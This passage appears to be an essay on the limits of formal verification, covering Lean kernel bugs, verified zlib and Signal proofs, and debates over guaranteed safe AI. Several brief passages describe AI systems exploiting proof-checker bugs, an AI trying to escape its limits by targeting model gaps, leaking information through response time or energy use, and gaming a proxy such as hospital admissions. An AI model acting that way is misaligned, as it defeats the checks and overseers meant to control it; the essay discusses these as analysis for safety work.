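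Nanoda did check that spot, but it missed the problem because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel. The false proof exploited the bugs in both checkers. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report. Two programs by different people are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident, but a second checker gives less assurance against an AI that can search for a weakness in each.

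Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He compares running a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. People went looking for these mistakes, so Paulson's point about false proofs in ordinary use stands, but the mistakes show that a second checker can block real errors.

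Lean's developers have since added more checkers and started proving things about the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes an October release that includes four kernels besides the official one and a single command that runs a proof through all of them. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a false statement such as 0 = 1. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. A compiler error can still make a correct program go wrong, so Breitner also produced a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which makes the assurance somewhat circular, but an error would now have to get past several quite different programs. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit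 a Lean bug without being asked to.

A bug-free kernel would still be useless if the logic it implements were contradictory. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the strengthened set theory, which would be a much bigger problem for mathematics than a bug in Lean.

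The kernel risk is real but small, and engineers know how to reduce it. Checking a proof with more kernels does not help when the statement itself is wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, on a website written by AI, applied Xena's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Every kernel accepted all 26, yet 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. In many of the further problems it lists, the file proves something exact about its own definition, while the page makes a claim about the real thing that the definition is meant to represent.

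### A verified program that could still be attacked

Programs raise the same problem, and in more ways. An AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and verified it. The main theorem, as presented by de Moura, is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. A "compressor" that left its input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also covers only data that the library itself compressed, but an attacker can send it any data to decompress.

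kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break this library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. According to results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application's own code, which is remarkable for this kind of software. They did turn up two bugs outside the part covered by the proofs. One was a denial-of-service flaw. The other was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and it was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The theorem held, but anyone who had chosen the library because it was "proved correct" and used it on files from strangers would have been exposed.

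### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Two larger projects in autumn 2026 reduced the runtime problem by proving properties of compiled machine code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the first, a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project started from the tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small program that feeds arbitrary data to part of a library. The researchers turned these tests into specifications, so Claude had to prove that the code would pass for every permitted input, whereas fuzzing can only try a sample.

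The specification requires the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points in 123 libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor type that few laptops or phones use. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, another proof assistant. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them.

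Requiring only that software never crash is a clever way around the specification problem. Nobody has to define what an image decoder is for, so the same requirement works for 123 different libraries. For the same reason, it leaves out most of what users want. A decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would meet the requirement. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, concerns this kind of fault, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, usually without triggering any failure that automated tools detect. The project proved more where somebody had already written the rules down. Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.

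### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind chose a harder specification. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. In the system, AlphaProof Code, one agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of agents searches for proofs. The system also includes a formal description of how the processor executes each instruction. It accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved, so the agents can't make their task easier by changing the goal.

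*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports four main properties. Handshake secrecy means outsiders can't learn the key two people agree on when they start a conversation. Authentication means each is really talking to the other. Forward secrecy protects earlier messages if somebody steals the current keys, and post-compromise security lets the conversation become secure again after such a theft. The proofs connect these properties to the unmodified compiled code, which nobody had done before for a widely used cryptographic protocol.

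The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. That is about 1/250 the length of the proof, but still far more than the single line that states the 8-dimensional sphere-packing theorem, which Math Inc.'s AI agent, Gauss, helped formalize.

DeepMind also tested whether the specification was strong enough to rule out known bugs. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure, which it could not have done if the specification had allowed the bug.

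The exclusions are substantial. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes, as excluded. Omitting key generation is important because if a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read every message, even though all of the theorems would still be true. The achievement is still impressive, but it doesn't prove that Signal as a whole is secure.

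### Whether specification is now the hard part

On the Verina benchmark in 2025, the best model wrote specifications that were sound (rejecting every wrong output) and complete (accepting every right output) for about half the tasks, but it rarely produced a successful proof. The proof score is badly out of date, because AI agents have since written 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal in four weeks. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification much cheaper, since a model has to try again whenever the checker rejects its proof.

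No checker gives that kind of feedback on a specification. Verina could grade specifications because people had already written correct ones for comparison, which new software doesn't have. Today's models would very likely beat the 2025 score on Verina's tasks, but that wouldn't show how often they capture what users of an unfamiliar program want. The two autumn projects suggest that the difficulty has moved. Anthropic and Theorem covered 123 libraries by choosing a property that hardly depends on what each library does, while DeepMind needed experts to decide what security means for a single protocol.

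Defenders of formal verification have good replies, the most obvious being that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, as the sphere-packing project showed. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the November proof runs to 17.4 million lines and that six checkers accepted it. People can know what the Riemann hypothesis is without reading those lines. Mathlib already contains a statement of it, and the Lean community explains that the library's maintainers have checked that statement against the original.

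Shared libraries also spread the work of review. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales, and everyone who builds on a definition has a chance to notice if it is wrong. But this protection may weaken if AI-written libraries keep growing faster than people can review them, because more theorems will then rest on definitions that nobody has read. De Moura puts Tau Ceti at over 3 million lines, compared with 2.5 million for Mathlib.

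People can test a definition by proving what ought to follow from it. According to Xena, Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is correctly stated. If Tau Ceti had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. The test is weaker against a definition that is too broad, which would add things to the list and make the theorem easier to prove. Somebody would also have to prove that everything on the list is a finite simple group.

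DeepMind ran the software version of this test when it reintroduced bugs. The test works well for mistakes that people already know about or consequences they can name. The flaws in the verified zlib fit neither category, and they were found only when somebody ran the program.

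## Whether real-world safety can be stated formally

Unlike the bytes in a compression library, viruses, power grids and people have no exact definition, so a proof about them applies only to a mathematical description of them. That description may be inaccurate, and the specification may leave out things people care about. Critics have made both points since the 1980s.

### The moon over Greenland

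On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon. The people assessing the threat decided that an attack was unlikely, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) concludes that a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. The designers hadn't thought of the moon when they modelled what the radar would detect. A specification based on the same model would have had the same gap, so the program could have met it perfectly and still raised the alarm.

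In Smith's account, a proof connects a program to a model, but no theory connects the model to the world. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call what such proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". Simulation has the same weakness, because a simulator is also built from a model. Smith thought the gap was unavoidable, since a model is only useful if it leaves things out. He once saw a traffic light turn green for the cross traffic while a tractor was still halfway across the junction, because the timing assumed faster vehicles.

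In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further, arguing that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs, which are physical causes inside a machine. He reasoned that we know how physical things behave only from experience, and that such knowledge is never certain. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

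This started a furious dispute, which Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, tried to settle. Barwise agreed that a theorem is certain only about the model, but the same is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers have unusually good models of computers. Bridge engineers had no perfect model either, yet according to Dalrymple and colleagues, better theory cut the share of bridges that collapsed within a decade from about 25% of those built in the 1870s to below 0.4%. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test its speed, its unproved assumptions and whether its interface does what they intended.

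I think Fetzer's critics win this exchange as far as computers are concerned.

In 1989, Barwise argued that showing a whole system does its job also requires modelling its surroundings and its users, including what the users believe and want. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, makes a related claim in a column quoted by egdaylight: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

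Andrew Dickson applied these arguments to guaranteed safe AI in 2024. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about the rover's 2021 landing on Mars, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Nora Ammann of ARIA quotes this example and answers Dickson point by point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

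### A braking guarantee on a wet road

A simplified illustration shows both the problem and the main replies to it. A self-driving car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to react to an obstacle, and then brakes at 8 m/s² or more. The distance it needs is the distance covered while reacting plus the distance covered while braking:

0.5·20 + 20²/(2·8) = 10 + 25 = 35 m

If the car always keeps a gap of 40 m, it provably stops in time. But if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 50 m, the car needs 60 m in all, and it hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this car because it assumes braking of at least 8 m/s².

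Ammann's first reply is conservative over-approximation. A model can be true without being exact. For example, it can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. For the car, the designers could assume braking of at least 4 m/s². The car would then have to keep a 60 m gap at full speed, or slow to 16 m/s when the gap is 40 m. Each condition the designers add makes the guarantee more dependable but the car less useful. Covering ice as well, with braking of 1 m/s², would increase the gap at full speed to 210 m.

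A designer can also use a set of models, such as one for each type of road and tyre, and require the proof to hold in all of them. This helps if one of the models is right, but it would not have helped at Thule if every model had left out the moon.

The next defence is the runtime monitor, which hands control to a backup when sensor readings contradict the model. A rain sensor could slow the car to 16 m/s before any obstacle appeared. But if the first sign of a wet road is poor braking in an emergency, the warning comes too late. Ammann therefore suggests letting the main controller act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead. The backup needs its own world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues say should make weaker assumptions. In the example, that model would have to assume wet-road braking, so the car would still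 need the longer gap wherever there might be water that its sensors can't detect in advance.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that this approach will extend to harder cases. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that people can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative. He likes runtime monitoring, but points out that nobody would need it if they had a real guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but it does less damage to the method, because the guarantee always depended on a condition that the monitor checks.

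### What a one-in-a-million bound is worth

The same problem affects guarantees stated as probabilities. Harm can happen when the model is right or when it is wrong, and the second case can't be more likely than the model being wrong in the first place. So:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, given that the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, and a regulator gives the model a 1% chance of being wrong. The regulator can then conclude only that the risk is below 1.0001%. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve this limit, but lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would barely change it.

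This is an upper bound, and the real risk may be far lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If a wrong model led to harm in one case in a thousand, the total risk would be at most about 11 in a million. But the regulator would need evidence for that rate, and the proof doesn't provide it. The proof doesn't provide the 1% either, which has to come from experiments, past performance and judgement.

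Dickson accused the approach's advocates of expecting failure rates of 0% in the physical world. Martinez Suñé replied that the 2024 paper proposes a quantified limit on risk, not zero risk. This is true of the paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro's claims about what an AI "provably" cannot do are closer to the view Dickson criticized.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. The inequality supports this, since someone who relies on testing has to add the probability that real use will differ from the tests. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model has only "moved [the problem] around a bit", and would rather people spent the time working out directly what might go wrong. The two views overlap, because building a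 world model also starts with a good list of what might go wrong.

### Measuring the world well enough

Even with perfect laws of physics, a proof about a particular situation would also need facts about that situation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Dickson argues that such data will be unavailable for most serious threats, and that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body.

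Ammann answers that this confuses safety with precision. Predicting how often a patient will cough would take an impossible amount of data. But to show that a virus can't infect people, researchers would only need to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius, and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so Ammann proposes pairing it with a store of antibodies against each suspicious protein. Ammann concedes that all this is beyond current capabilities.

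It is a good example of how over-approximation can shrink a problem. But it still requires a complete list of the relevant proteins and reliable predictions of how they interact, and it covers only one way DNA can do harm. Hatfield-Dodds stresses how much of biology is unknown, and says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro, replying under Ammann's post, said that he and Tegmark had intended a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof to show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. He said they had never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. Using a list is much more practical, but the proof then no longer covers the biology. It shows only that the machine obeys the board, which still has to be right about what is safe.

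Somebody must also confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware, but still lists this as an open challenge in the programme thesis of May 2026.

### People and adversaries

Better instruments would help with viruses and roads, but less with people, who change their behaviour in response to the system. Smith noticed that designers often avoid this difficulty by specifying only what the machine does after each action by its operator. They can then prove that it raises the voltage on a certain line by 3 volts, but not that it launches a missile only if the attack is real. Leaving people out of the system makes proofs about it easier, but people caught the mistake at Thule.

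Guaranteed safe AI involves listing what people might do. This works for a pedestrian, who can move only so fast, but not for a conversation, where almost anything might be said and a listener might do almost anything as a result. Ammann accepts this and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It fits electricity grids and supply chains better, because the behaviour of thousands of customers averages out.

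One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate a person, and limiting the AI to messages that short. The same commenter noted that an AI could still pass extra information through its response time or energy use. The safe number of bits is also unknown.

Adversaries increase the risk. The 1% in the earlier calculation describes a model that might be wrong by accident, but an attacker, or an AI trying to escape its limits, will search for the places where the model is wrong and act there. A gap that would almost never matter by chance may then matter every time. Omohundro's reply is to state what the attacker can do. Proofs about the software are enough if attackers can reach a system only through its digital channels, but the proof also needs a physical model if they can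 touch the hardware. Cryptographers have worked this way very successfully for decades, though the method still depends on the attacker having no options outside the list. Ammann limits the approach to AI that cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, a restriction that matters for anyone hoping to contain a superintelligence.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most worrying scenarios, in which an AI reliably carries out complicated plans, could happen only if accurate models of the world were possible. If such models are possible, people can use them for safety. But a verifier has to account for every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to understand only one that works. The AI's model might also be inside a neural network that no one can read.

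### Defining harm

Even if a model could perfectly predict every consequence of an action, someone would still have to specify which consequences count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed. They consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs. Deception is similarly hard to define. A seller who truthfully says that an inspector examined the roof last year, but doesn't mention that the roof failed the inspection, has deceived the buyer without making a false statement. A formal definition would have to refer to what the seller intended and what the buyer came to believe.

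Designers can use something measurable instead, such as hospital admissions in place of harm. But a substitute that works well in ordinary conditions can fail once a capable system optimises for it. For example, an AI could reduce admissions by making hospitals harder to reach.

Over-approximation helps only partly. A cautious rule can forbid every doubtful case, but people must still agree on which cases are doubtful, and monitoring can't detect a violation that nobody has defined. Restricting the system to a narrow domain works much better. A power grid operator can require the frequency and line temperatures to stay within set limits without a theory of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifying the whole system instead of its parts. "The car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The car must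 still detect the pedestrian, so part of the difficulty becomes a measurement problem.

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This is sensible for medicine. If a patient has a 30% chance of dying without an operation and a 10% chance with it, an absolute limit of 1% would forbid the operation, while a relative one would allow it. But doing nothing would always pass, so the specification also has to require the system to be useful. The comparison also assumes that everyone agrees death is the outcome to measure. For less obvious cases, the programme is looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate and bargain over acceptable risks. That could make a specification legitimate, but not necessarily correct.

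Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to powerful general AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow guarantees could add up: if power, water and software were all much harder to attack, a rogue AI could do less damage. That would be a large benefit, but it would protect the world against AI without showing that any general-purpose AI is safe.

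### "Any problem specifiable unambiguously"

Math Inc. claims on its vision page that its approach will extend to "any problem specifiable unambiguously and verifiable through pure logic". It gives program behaviour, chip verification, game strategy, protein folding and the development of AI algorithms as examples. Taken literally, the claim is modest, because its two conditions exclude most of the difficulties above. Some of the examples meet those conditions much more fully than others.

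Game strategy meets these conditions fully when the rules are complete, as in chess, because a model has nothing to represent beyond the rules. Chip verification meets them for the design, but the factory still has to make the chip as designed. Protein folding is harder to classify. Finding the shape with the lowest energy according to a given formula is an unambiguous problem, and a system like Gauss might one day prove that it has the answer. But biologists use experiments to find out whether a real protein takes that shape in a living cell, because that depends on how good the formula is and what else is in the cell.

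The page also promises "verifiable solutions" for disease cures. A proof could establish that a molecule binds to its target in a model, or that a trial's statistics follow from its data. But nobody can derive the most important claim, that patients will recover, from axioms.

Formal proof is still useful in science. Researchers make mistakes in long derivations and in simulation code, and a checker could catch many of them. According to Ammann's thesis, as this checking becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to examine. They can do this for a theorem about spheres by reading a few definitions, but a drug or a power grid requires measurements, trials and arguments about acceptable risk, and faster theorem-proving speeds up only some of that work.
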